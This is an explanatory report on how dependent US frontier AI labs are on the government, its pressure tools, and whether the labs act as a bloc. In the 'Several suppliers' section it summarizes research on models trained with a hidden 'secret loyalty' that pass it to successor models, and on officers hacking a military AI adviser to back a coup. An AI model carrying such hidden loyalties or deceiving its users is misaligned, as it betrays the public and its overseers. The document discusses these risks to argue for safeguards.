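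Because the threshold is secret and the framework is unpublished, outsiders couldn't tell why the NSA took longer to review one model than another. If it took the full 30 days over Anthropic's next model and cleared a similar one from OpenAI in three days, Anthropic's model might be better at hacking, or officials might still be angry about what happened in February.

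## How much each lab depends on the government and on shared suppliers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each lose their Pentagon agreements without much effect on their revenue. xAI is more exposed, because its parent, SpaceX, gets about a fifth of its revenue from the US government. All four labs also need chips and data centers, and many of the companies that supply these have government contracts of their own to protect.

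### What the agreements are worth to each lab

Each 2025 prototype agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, or an average of at most $100 million a year over two years. The table compares this annual amount with each company's revenue. A run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Company | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | About $9 billion (run rate) | 1.1% |
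| Anthropic, July 2026 | $65 billion (run rate) | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $15 billion to $20 billion (run rate) | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Well under 0.1% |
| SpaceX's AI business, 2025 | $3.2 billion | 3.1% |

The run rates for 2025 come from *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025). It appeared that September, so the Anthropic figure was the company's own projection and the OpenAI figure was a range of outside estimates. Reuters attributed the $65 billion to an unnamed source.

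Even these small percentages probably overstate the labs' dependence, because they are based on the Pentagon spending up to the ceiling. It committed only about $2 million to each lab at signing, or 0.02 percent of $9 billion.

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. The company confirmed this in its 2026 prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that its recorded revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, 1 percent of which is $46 million. It is unclear whether the government share includes sales to agencies through a cloud provider or a contractor such as Palantir. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so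 it hasn't had to publish a comparable figure.

The same contract mattered more to Anthropic when it was smaller. At the start of 2025 its annualized revenue was about $1 billion, so $100 million would have been a tenth of that. By the summer of 2026, $100 million was less than 0.2 percent. By the time Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out, the company could therefore afford to lose the money much more easily.

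Google has more government business at stake as a cloud company than as an AI lab. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. That is 45 times the ceiling of Google's prototype agreement, though the four companies share it. Unlike Google, a traditional defense contractor such as Lockheed Martin makes most of its sales to the US government.

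### SpaceX's government business

SpaceX published its prospectus in May 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026), the US government provided 20.9 percent of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion, and no other customer provided more than 10 percent. The government's share had fallen from 25.2 percent in 2023.

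Most of the money the government pays SpaceX presumably goes to rocket launches and satellite services. Even if the Pentagon spent up to the ceiling of xAI's agreement, the $100 million a year would be less than 3 percent of what the government pays SpaceX. Semafor reports that SpaceX's AI business, which includes Grok and the social network X, lost $1.2 billion in 2025. The business therefore relies on money from the rest of the company or from investors.

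Musk controls 85 percent of the votes at SpaceX. If the Pentagon wanted to use xAI's Grok for something he disliked, he would have to weigh his objection against the risk to SpaceX's launch contracts. SpaceX told investors that the government could unilaterally declare it ineligible for new contracts. It also warned that its government business could suffer if relations with the Trump administration soured (Washington Technology, *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk*, 2026). xAI is therefore less free to refuse the Pentagon than it would be if only its own small contract were at stake.

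The government, SpaceX's largest customer, would also find it hard to carry out such a threat because it relies on the company's rockets to reach orbit. In the same filing, SpaceX warned that foreign governments and commercial customers might stay away if they came to see it as aligned with Washington or the armed forces.

SpaceX will soon depend less on the government because of its agreements with Anthropic, which the Pentagon has excluded. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, under agreements that run into 2029. The payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the plan holds, SpaceX will then earn about $37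 billion a year from Anthropic, nearly twice its entire revenue in 2025 and more than nine times what it earned from the US government.

### The $5.8 billion total

Larger totals for military AI spending can make the labs look more dependent on the government than they are. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked in the last fiscal year for work with nine AI companies. It covered companies that had recently won awards from CDAO, the office behind the 2025 prototypes, or that owned a sizable stake in one that had.

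The total covers the nine companies' work for the Pentagon in general, so it presumably includes a lot of cloud computing and other software unrelated to frontier models. The roughly $8 million committed under the four prototype agreements is about 0.14 percent of it. The magazine says the companies' contract ceilings are much higher.

The $5.8 billion is also about 0.6 percent of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion. Five traditional contractors (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) together receive about a third of the money the Pentagon commits to contracts each year. So the AI companies aren't yet a large part of the defense industry, and most frontier labs don't yet get much of their business from defense work.

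### Who supplies and owns the labs

Anthropic spends far more on computing power than it earns from the government. By the end of September 2026 it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The table lists the largest publicly known commitments and shows whether each supplier was among the eight companies the Pentagon named in May 2026 for work on classified networks.

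| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Named for classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | No |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Yes |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion, to rent Nvidia chips | No |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Yes |

The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the companies deliver it. The Nscale and Lambda figure comes from an earlier draft of the prospectus, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

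Anthropic plans to buy almost $400 billion of computing power from four companies that accepted the "lawful use" wording it refused. Accepting the wording doesn't oblige them to impose it on Anthropic, and nothing in the published accounts of the filing suggests that any of them has tried. But if the government wanted to put pressure on Anthropic indirectly, it could start with these suppliers.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales provided 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favor their own models. Moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming".

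Amazon and Google were also due to own 14.7 percent and 13.7 percent of Anthropic after the November listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Their shares carry no votes, and Amazon has no board or observer seat, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Amazon and Google can't outvote them on military policy, so any influence the two companies have comes from supplying computing power and customers.

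These investments could also protect Anthropic. Hegseth's post of February 2026 would have forced Amazon to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. By November, Amazon's stake was worth about $158 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036. Amazon shares the Pentagon's main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, with three other companies. It also has other government business, including work for intelligence agencies, so it might still have sided with the government. But it had a strong reason to argue against the order. The more Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, the more money they would lose by abandoning it.

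OpenAI shares some partners with Anthropic. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor in 2024 and now also invests in Anthropic. Oracle leases data centers for OpenAI and is on the Pentagon's cloud contract. Nvidia guarantees part of OpenAI's rent in Ohio, and SpaceXAI rents Nvidia's chips to Anthropic. SpaceX thus earns billions from Anthropic while competing with it through Grok, and Google does the same through Gemini.

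A lab can reduce its dependence on any one cloud provider by using several, as Anthropic does. It can't easily avoid relying on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), because Taiwan has most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. A lab that switched from Nvidia's chips to Google's would still rely on factories there. Anthropic told investors that TSMC had at times been unable to meet demand.

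### People with ties to both sides

The Army has commissioned four technology executives as officers in a unit called Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps, to help it adopt new technology. They are Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and two people formerly of OpenAI, Bob McGrew and Kevin Weil, who is now at Meta. None comes from Anthropic, Google or xAI.

Most of the other ties that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes involve investors and defense technology companies:

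- Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts.
- Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, a company that does AI work for the military.
- Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, came from Anduril.
- Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in defense technology, sits on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board.
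- Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner at 1789 Capital, which has invested in Reflection AI. The magazine reports that he led the deal.

The last of these raises the clearest question about a classified-network agreement, though it doesn't prove that anyone intervened on Reflection's behalf.

Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, helped lay the groundwork for the prototype agreements. He praised the Pentagon's use of other transaction agreements before Congress in 2018, then recommended them in 2019 as chair of the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group. He later led a national commission that called for faster adoption of military AI, and critics objected to the conflict of interest because he was investing in AI startups at the time. At OpenAI, former Pentagon employee Caroline Zier now leads work on limiting military uses, Broadband Breakfast reported.

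Personal ties like these can help a company get officials to listen, but they don't reliably predict how the government will treat a lab. Collin Burns lost his post at the government's AI testing center because of his ties to Anthropic, and Musk fell out with the president he had worked for.

AI companies also spend money to influence the government. Donations from the same nine companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. The companies' spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over the past decade, though the five big traditional contractors still spend far more.

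### Pressure without a contract

A lab that gets only a small share of its revenue from government contracts would lose little revenue if the government canceled them, but the government could still harm the rest of its business. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic listed investigations, selective enforcement and visa decisions among the political risks in its prospectus. The table lists the other main ways the government could harm a lab.

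| Method | What it can do to a lab | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Restrict who may use a model | The Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Make defense contractors stop using its products for military work | The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic |
| Permits and federal land | Delay or shrink its data centers | OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio |
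| Security clearances | Keep its staff off classified projects | No known withdrawal from a frontier lab, but Anthropic's vetting took 18 months |
| Investigations and selective enforcement | Impose legal costs and frighten investors | The FTC's industry-wide probe, though there is no evidence that it singles out any lab |
| Visas | Prevent foreign staff from working in the United States | No known case, but Anthropic warned investors about it |

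Export controls had the fastest effect. The Commerce Department's June order applied worldwide, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied. The company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the order, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the restrictions in late June.

The government accounts for less than 1 percent of Anthropic's sales, yet it took two products away from all of the company's customers at once. Anthropic warned investors that this could happen again. A lab with no federal contracts would be just as vulnerable.

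The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, which also gives it power over Nvidia. A dispute that made a lab's supplier more cautious could therefore affect the lab even if it had no part in the dispute.

The government can also scare off a lab's commercial customers without legal power over them. In March, Anthropic had to publicly reassure defense contractors that they could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that government actions could damage its relationships with commercial customers and business partners, whether or not those actions were ultimately upheld.

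Anthropic has more to lose from government pressure on the rest of its business than from losing the Pentagon contract. It earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. If government pressure drove away a tenth of its business, it would lose $6.8 billion a year, which is 68 times the most it could have earned annually from the Pentagon under its 2025 agreement. The one-tenth is only an illustration, because Anthropic's growth since February makes it hard to tell how much business the dispute has cost it.

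Growth and investors' money have protected Anthropic so far. In March, Fortune (2026) wrote that the designation could be devastating for Anthropic's investors, who had recently valued the company at $380 billion. Its IPO in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. After the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

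Anthropic could easily do without government contracts for years, but a long decline in commercial sales would be much harder to survive. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its listing was expected to bring in another $79.4 billion. But its commitments for computing power are more than four times those two sums combined, and it owes much of that money even if customers leave.

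## Whether several labs tied to one government act as one

By 2024, writers on AI policy were arguing that the US government could come to direct the leading labs without buying or merging them. They disagreed about how far this would go and whether it would be good. Other critics worry that the labs will instead end up directing the government.

### Control without ownership

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a government that gradually gains control over AI labs by adding policy measures as its worries about national security grow. It lists thirteen groups of measures, including oversight of a lab's daily operations, limits on its customers and computing power, and part ownership. Full nationalization would be a last resort, because taking over companies worth trillions of dollars would be extremely difficult and would conflict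 with most US policymakers' belief in private competition.

A reply in the online discussion of the essay distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it. The government may only want to control what affects national security, such as hacking, weapons development and what reaches China. It could do that and leave the rest of a lab's business alone.

In 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, and officials approved the first customers for an OpenAI model one by one. That June, Deutscher (2026) raised the possibility of partial government ownership in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. In *Anthropic isn't the end of man*, a Mint columnist expects Washington to strictly control public access to the most powerful future models, if the public gets them at all.

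The term "soft nationalization" is so broad that, on a loose reading, it would cover any heavily regulated industry. The essay itself predicts that the boundary between regulation and nationalization will become hazy, and the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly warns that the word "nationalization" can "obscure as much as it clarifies". Even if a government had a lot of control over every lab, the labs wouldn't be acting as one if it used that control differently with each.

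Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI lab employee, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad human-level ability or better.) He expected the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. But he didn't think the researchers had to become government employees. The labs might instead work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies.

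*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts as of May 2026, found that most of the ones about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. The political ones had done worse. The labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided the trillions, and the government hadn't used the Defense Production Act for such a project. His deadline hasn't passed yet. However, his Boeing comparison is such an easy standard to meet that the existing Pentagon agreements arguably come close already.

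### How separate labs could become a bloc

Labs with different owners could still end up acting as one, in five steps:

1. The government punishes a lab that refuses a use, and the punishment goes well beyond the lost contract.
2. A rival with a similar model takes over the work.
3. The lab that refused has paid a high price and has at most delayed the use.
4. The other labs notice, and drop any restrictions they expect the government to reject.
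5. Eventually, the only restrictions left are ones the government was willing to accept.

The labs don't have to talk to one another for this to happen, and they may all dislike the result.

There is some direct evidence that officials were thinking about the other labs when they threatened Anthropic. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), published eight days before Hegseth's deadline, reported that an official acknowledged the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Jeremy Lewin, an undersecretary of state quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*, wrote that the dispute "isn’t about Anthropic or the specific conditions at issue" but about a broader premise.

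The evidence that the threat frightened the other labs is weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argued that every American company should be protesting loudly, and that those that weren't must be "too scared they’ll be next". But a company might also keep quiet because it doesn't care, or because it hopes to win Anthropic's customers. Some companies did speak up, including OpenAI, which publicly opposed the designation.

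Punishing a lab is also somewhat at odds with replacing it. Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* argues that this sort of pressure starts only when the government relies on a product and can't easily replace it. That fits what happened in February 2026, when a senior official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Now that the Pentagon has other models, it has less need to threaten anyone and can behave like an ordinary customer.

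The defense industry shows that one buyer can reshape a whole industry it doesn't own. In the fall of 1993, William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, invited about two dozen defense executives to a dinner that became known as "the Last Supper" and told them to expect deep and lasting cuts in military spending. Over the next two decades, mergers reduced more than 75 firms to five, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But Perry had so much influence because those companies depended on the Pentagon for their sales, and most frontier labs don't. The Pentagon is also now trying to add suppliers, whereas the Last Supper left it with fewer.

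The argument's last step makes it hard to disprove. OpenAI kept some restrictions that Google apparently didn't, but someone who believes the labs act as a bloc can reply that the government must have been willing to accept them. That reply could explain any surviving restriction, so the survival of some can't settle the question.

### What a refusal can prevent

One lab's refusal may achieve little if the government asks every lab to allow the same use, needs only one to accept, and can do the job with any of their models. If each lab also decides independently and refuses with the same probability, *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* labs accepts is 1 − *q*ⁿ.

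If each lab is as likely to refuse as to accept, *q* is 0.5. With four labs, the chance that at least one accepts is then 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent, and with eight it is 99.6 percent. The 0.5 is an illustration, since nobody knows how often labs refuse. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one of four labs accepts | Chance that at least one of eight accepts |
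|---|---|---|
| Each lab refuses with probability 0.5 | 94% | 99.6% |
| Employee pressure raises this to 0.8 at one lab | 90% | 99.4% |
| Employee pressure raises it to 0.8 at every lab | 59% | 83% |
| The labs follow a shared norm half the time | 72% | 75% |
| Only two labs have a good enough model | 75% | 75% |
| Only one lab has a good enough model | 50% | 50% |

Employee pressure at one lab does little unless it spreads to the others. A successful protest at one of four labs lowers the chance that the government finds a supplier by only 4 percentage points, because the other three are still available. If Google's staff had won their April 2026 campaign against classified work, the Pentagon would still have had OpenAI and xAI. With eight labs, each would have to refuse about 92 percent of the time for there to be a 50 percent chance that they all refuse.

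A shared norm has a much larger effect. The example in the table assumes that the labs follow a common standard on half of all requests and decide independently on the rest. The standard is as likely to require refusal as acceptance. Each lab still refuses half of all requests, but the labs now often refuse the same ones, so adding more labs makes little difference. Fully independent labs are therefore worse at preventing a use than labs that share some principles. Someone who wants the labs to be a check on the government should hope for some agreement among them, as long as the government doesn't choose what they agree on.

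The labs had the beginnings of a shared norm in February 2026. Altman said OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic, and sources told Axios that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Amodei's concerns. This norm wasn't enough to make the labs refuse together, though it may have helped OpenAI get its limits on surveillance.

Several of the eight companies approved for classified networks mainly supply cloud services or chips, so fewer labs can do the work when a task needs a top model. If only OpenAI, Google and xAI can provide one, the chance that at least one accepts is 87.5 percent, compared with 99.6 percent for all eight companies. But if a model that anyone can download is good enough, the government can run it on its own computers without asking a lab.

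A lab whose model is clearly the best can therefore prevent more by refusing, at least until the others catch up, which may not take long. Even when the government finds a replacement, the refusal can delay its work. The Pentagon needed more than seven months to move off Claude.

None of these figures depends on the labs acting as a bloc. Independent companies competing for one customer would also produce the 94 percent. The labs act as a bloc only if they all accept, which is much less likely if they decide independently. Suppose Anthropic has refused and each of the three remaining labs has a 50 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one accepts is 87.5 percent, but the chance that all three accept is 12.5 percent.

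If seeing Anthropic's punishment lowers each lab's chance of refusing to 20 percent, the government's chance of finding a supplier rises from 87.5 to about 99 percent, while the chance that all three accept rises from 12.5 to about 51 percent. Punishing one lab therefore does much more to get all the others to accept than to help the government find a replacement.

### Reasons to expect independence

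The labs have different owners and compete for the same customers and engineers, so each has reasons to differ from the others. A lab known for its restrictions can attract staff who dislike military work, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, points out that competition can also lead companies to examine one another's systems and try to look more responsible than their rivals. It adds that customers reward safer products only if they can tell which products are safer. This is a serious limitation for classified work, where the public sees almost nothing.

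The labs also choose different military projects. In the Pentagon's $100 million contest for software that directs drone swarms, xAI was the only frontier lab to enter its own bid, Axios reported. OpenAI took part only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection. These different choices suggest that the labs do not yet act as a bloc on every military question. However, companies were free to skip the contest, so it provides little evidence of what they would do if the Pentagon insisted.

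Commercial revenue and the courts also give the labs some protection, but neither is enough by itself. The government can hurt a lab's other business, and Anthropic won in one court but lost in another.

Congress could do more than any court because it can rewrite the laws the Pentagon relies on. Restraint has some support in both parties. The Council on Foreign Relations says that Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, agree in opposing the administration's interventions in companies. So far, though, senators have mostly asked the administration questions about its treatment of the labs, and it can answer slowly or not at all.

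The government is also too divided to manage the labs closely, as GSA's renewal with Anthropic showed. Forethought adds that officials have limited time and there is only one president, so the more AI projects there are, the less closely the government can work with each. This is a good argument against the government running several labs day to day, but a weaker one against the labs acting as a bloc, because putting a standard clause in every contract takes officials little time. Hegseth's January memo, for example, set the "any lawful use" rule for every supplier at once.

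The Council on Foreign Relations argues that people pay too much attention to each of the administration's interventions in the market and miss the single, evolving pattern they form. If so, the disagreements among agencies may not matter much, because officials who argue about Anthropic may still share a view of what companies owe the state.

### Several suppliers and the danger from insiders

Even if all the labs obey the government, buying from several prevents any single company's staff from controlling the state's AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a very small group might seize power with AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, planning and hacking. One danger is a "secret loyalty", where somebody at a lab trains a model to appear to serve the public while actually serving one person. A chief executive could put a secret loyalty into one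 model, which could pass it on to later models it helps build, including models for the military.

If there were only one AI project, nobody outside it might have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in its models, and every government system would share the flaw. With several projects, the models can monitor one another. Forethought therefore recommends that governments use AI from multiple independent projects to develop military systems. The Pentagon's agreements with several labs are a step in this direction, but the safeguard only works if the labs' models are also used to check one another.

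Contracting with several suppliers may not help if most people use the same one. In one of the paper's scenarios, the military has several AI advisers, but most personnel rely on the best one. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. The range of models on GenAI.mil would therefore protect the Pentagon only if its staff used more than one.

Having multiple suppliers protects better against a treacherous lab executive than against a treacherous government official. According to the paper, senior officials could use their positions to seize power even when several AI companies are similarly capable. If every lab has agreed to all uses the government considers lawful, an official who wants to abuse the technology has several compliant systems to choose from.

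Forethought hoped that contracts would help with this second danger. It recommended that both the labs and the government have real bargaining power, including the power to veto especially dangerous projects. It also expected usage terms to last, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. In 2026, however, the Pentagon asked the labs to agree to new terms, and most did.

In an earlier paper, the group considered whether Western AGI development should be centralized in one project. They thought this would probably be harmful because it would concentrate too much power, but stressed that they were very unsure. A single project might, for example, reduce racing between Western companies and be easier to protect from spies. They also argued that the government could be heavily involved without creating a single project, by using defense contracts or public-private partnerships.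 The Pentagon has chosen contracts, which keep the labs separate but don't guarantee that any of them can refuse the government.

### Whether the labs capture the government

Some critics think the labs are the ones gaining power. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues from the left that the public should take over an industry that is "embedding itself within the Security State". By contrast, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes both full public ownership and softer versions such as government equity stakes, arguing that they replace competition and experimentation with central planning.

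An industry can capture its customer through expertise, because a customer that can't check a product has to rely on the seller's claims. The labs know far more about their models than officials do, and under its contracts the Pentagon asks them to forecast the risks of their own products, which Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute considers a conflict of interest. The Brennan Center for Justice questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check these privately owned systems and monitor their performance. It also reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its own testing of major weapons systems and its work assessing the risk to civilians.

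As the military builds more of its work around AI, its dependence on suppliers will probably also make it easier for them to raise prices or resist oversight. The Pentagon plans to raise spending on the Maven Smart System to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the original budget, and it has already found that removing one model from that platform is hard.

The Pentagon can still drop a supplier. It eventually removed Claude, and the Army had earlier reassigned Microsoft's contract for augmented reality headsets, worth up to $22 billion, to Anduril when the work didn't produce an effective prototype. In both cases the work went to other technology companies. The government may be able to do without any particular firm but still depend on the industry as a whole, especially on questions where all the firms want the same thing, such as more AI spending and lighter regulation.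 Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that leading AI companies now influence national security policy and present too much regulation as a security liability.

So a bloc and capture could exist at the same time. The Pentagon might dictate what the military may do with the models, while the labs shape how much the Pentagon buys and how carefully anyone tests the products. Both sides would get what they cared about most, and outsiders who wanted stricter limits on use or better oversight would lose.

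Forethought describes a more distant danger that doesn't depend on who has more power. Governments funded by oil or other resources often become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes. If AI companies one day paid most of the government's revenue, it might become less accountable to its citizens too.

### Who should decide on military use

The main democratic argument for government control is that nobody elected the heads of the labs. Aschenbrenner expects AI much smarter than humans to be the most powerful military weapon of its time, at least at first, and thinks no chief executive should command it alone. In Situational Awareness, he points out that society relies on courts, constitutions, laws and long-established norms to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check, rather than giving private companies nuclear weapons of their own.

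Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was, on the surface, "a normal market give and take". It reasons that existing weapons such as tanks and hand grenades don't come with ethical guardrails, and that a department that buys them can reasonably demand AI that meets its needs.

Canceling the contract would have addressed both arguments, because officials would still have decided how the military fights. *Anthropic and the DoW* calls that step perfectly legitimate and says the Pentagon had no reason to go further.

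The democratic argument also doesn't favor the Pentagon over Congress. Hegseth was appointed, whereas members of Congress are elected and write the laws that determine what "all lawful uses" means. If those laws permit mass surveillance through purchased data because nobody foresaw what AI could do with it, the most democratic solution is for Congress to decide whether to allow such surveillance. Until then, letting the Pentagon do whatever the law permits gives it powers that no legislature knowingly granted. This makes Anthropic's hesitation easier to defend, though it doesn't give the company a right to decide for everyone.

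A more serious problem is that AI could replace many of the people who might refuse illegal orders. Aschenbrenner counts on generals refusing such orders as one of the safeguards on government power. Forethought imagines a military that buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. In some situations, the robots would then obey an illegal order that human soldiers might have rejected.

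Forethought proposes training military AI to obey the law and refuse orders to break it. This would fit well with democratic control because legislators, not a company, would set the limits. But Forethought concedes that it isn't clear how a model should interpret the law when people disagree about what it says. A "lawful use" clause doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify whether the model should judge what is lawful or accept the Pentagon's view. Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) is therefore right that the dispute matters less for whether Anthropic was right to refuse than for showing how hard it is to govern AI when the stakes are high.

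### Telling a bloc from ordinary competition

Competition for one large customer leads labs to sign similar contracts and to quickly replace a lab that refuses, so neither pattern can show that the labs form a bloc. The observations in this table would be more useful for judging whether they do.

| What to observe | Competition for one customer | State-centered bloc |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of refusing | The lab loses the work it refused, or at most the contract | The lab also loses other customers, permits or the right to sell its products |
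| The terms offered to the lab with the best model | Better than its rivals get | The same as everyone else's |
| A lab that has refused, once the government has replaced it | The government leaves it alone | The government keeps up the pressure until the lab changes its terms |
| Requests that aren't part of any contract | Some labs openly decline | Every lab complies |
| A new president with different priorities | Each lab responds in its own way | All the labs change their policies in the same direction within months |

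A single case won't settle whether the labs act as one. They might all change their policies after an election because they had come to agree with the new president, for instance, or because voters and customers had changed their minds too. The evidence would be much more convincing if the labs gave way to the government on something that lost them money or staff and brought them no new business.

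A lab that accepted a term before the government punished Anthropic can't have done so because of the punishment. By February 19, one lab, which a source told Axios was xAI, had already told the Pentagon that it accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. Its acceptance is poor evidence of fear, especially since Musk had long mocked his rivals' approach to safety. A senior official was confident that OpenAI and Google would follow, but people familiar with those talks were less sure. Both signed later, and either fear or the chance to take over Claude's work could explain why.

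Much of the best evidence is private, including the full text of the agreements and earlier drafts showing which terms each side gave up. If a lab refused to allow a particular use and kept its contract, that would be strong evidence that the labs don't act as a bloc, but neither side would have much reason to announce the refusal.

The clearest public test would be another open refusal, this time by a lab that the Pentagon could easily replace. The government no longer has the shortage of approved models that gave it a practical reason to pressure Anthropic. If it simply gave the work to another lab after the next refusal, Anthropic's treatment would look more like the result of a bad shortage and a bitter quarrel. If it targeted the lab's other customers, as it did with Anthropic's, it would be punishing a refusal that had caused it almost no difficulty, most likely to warn the other labs.
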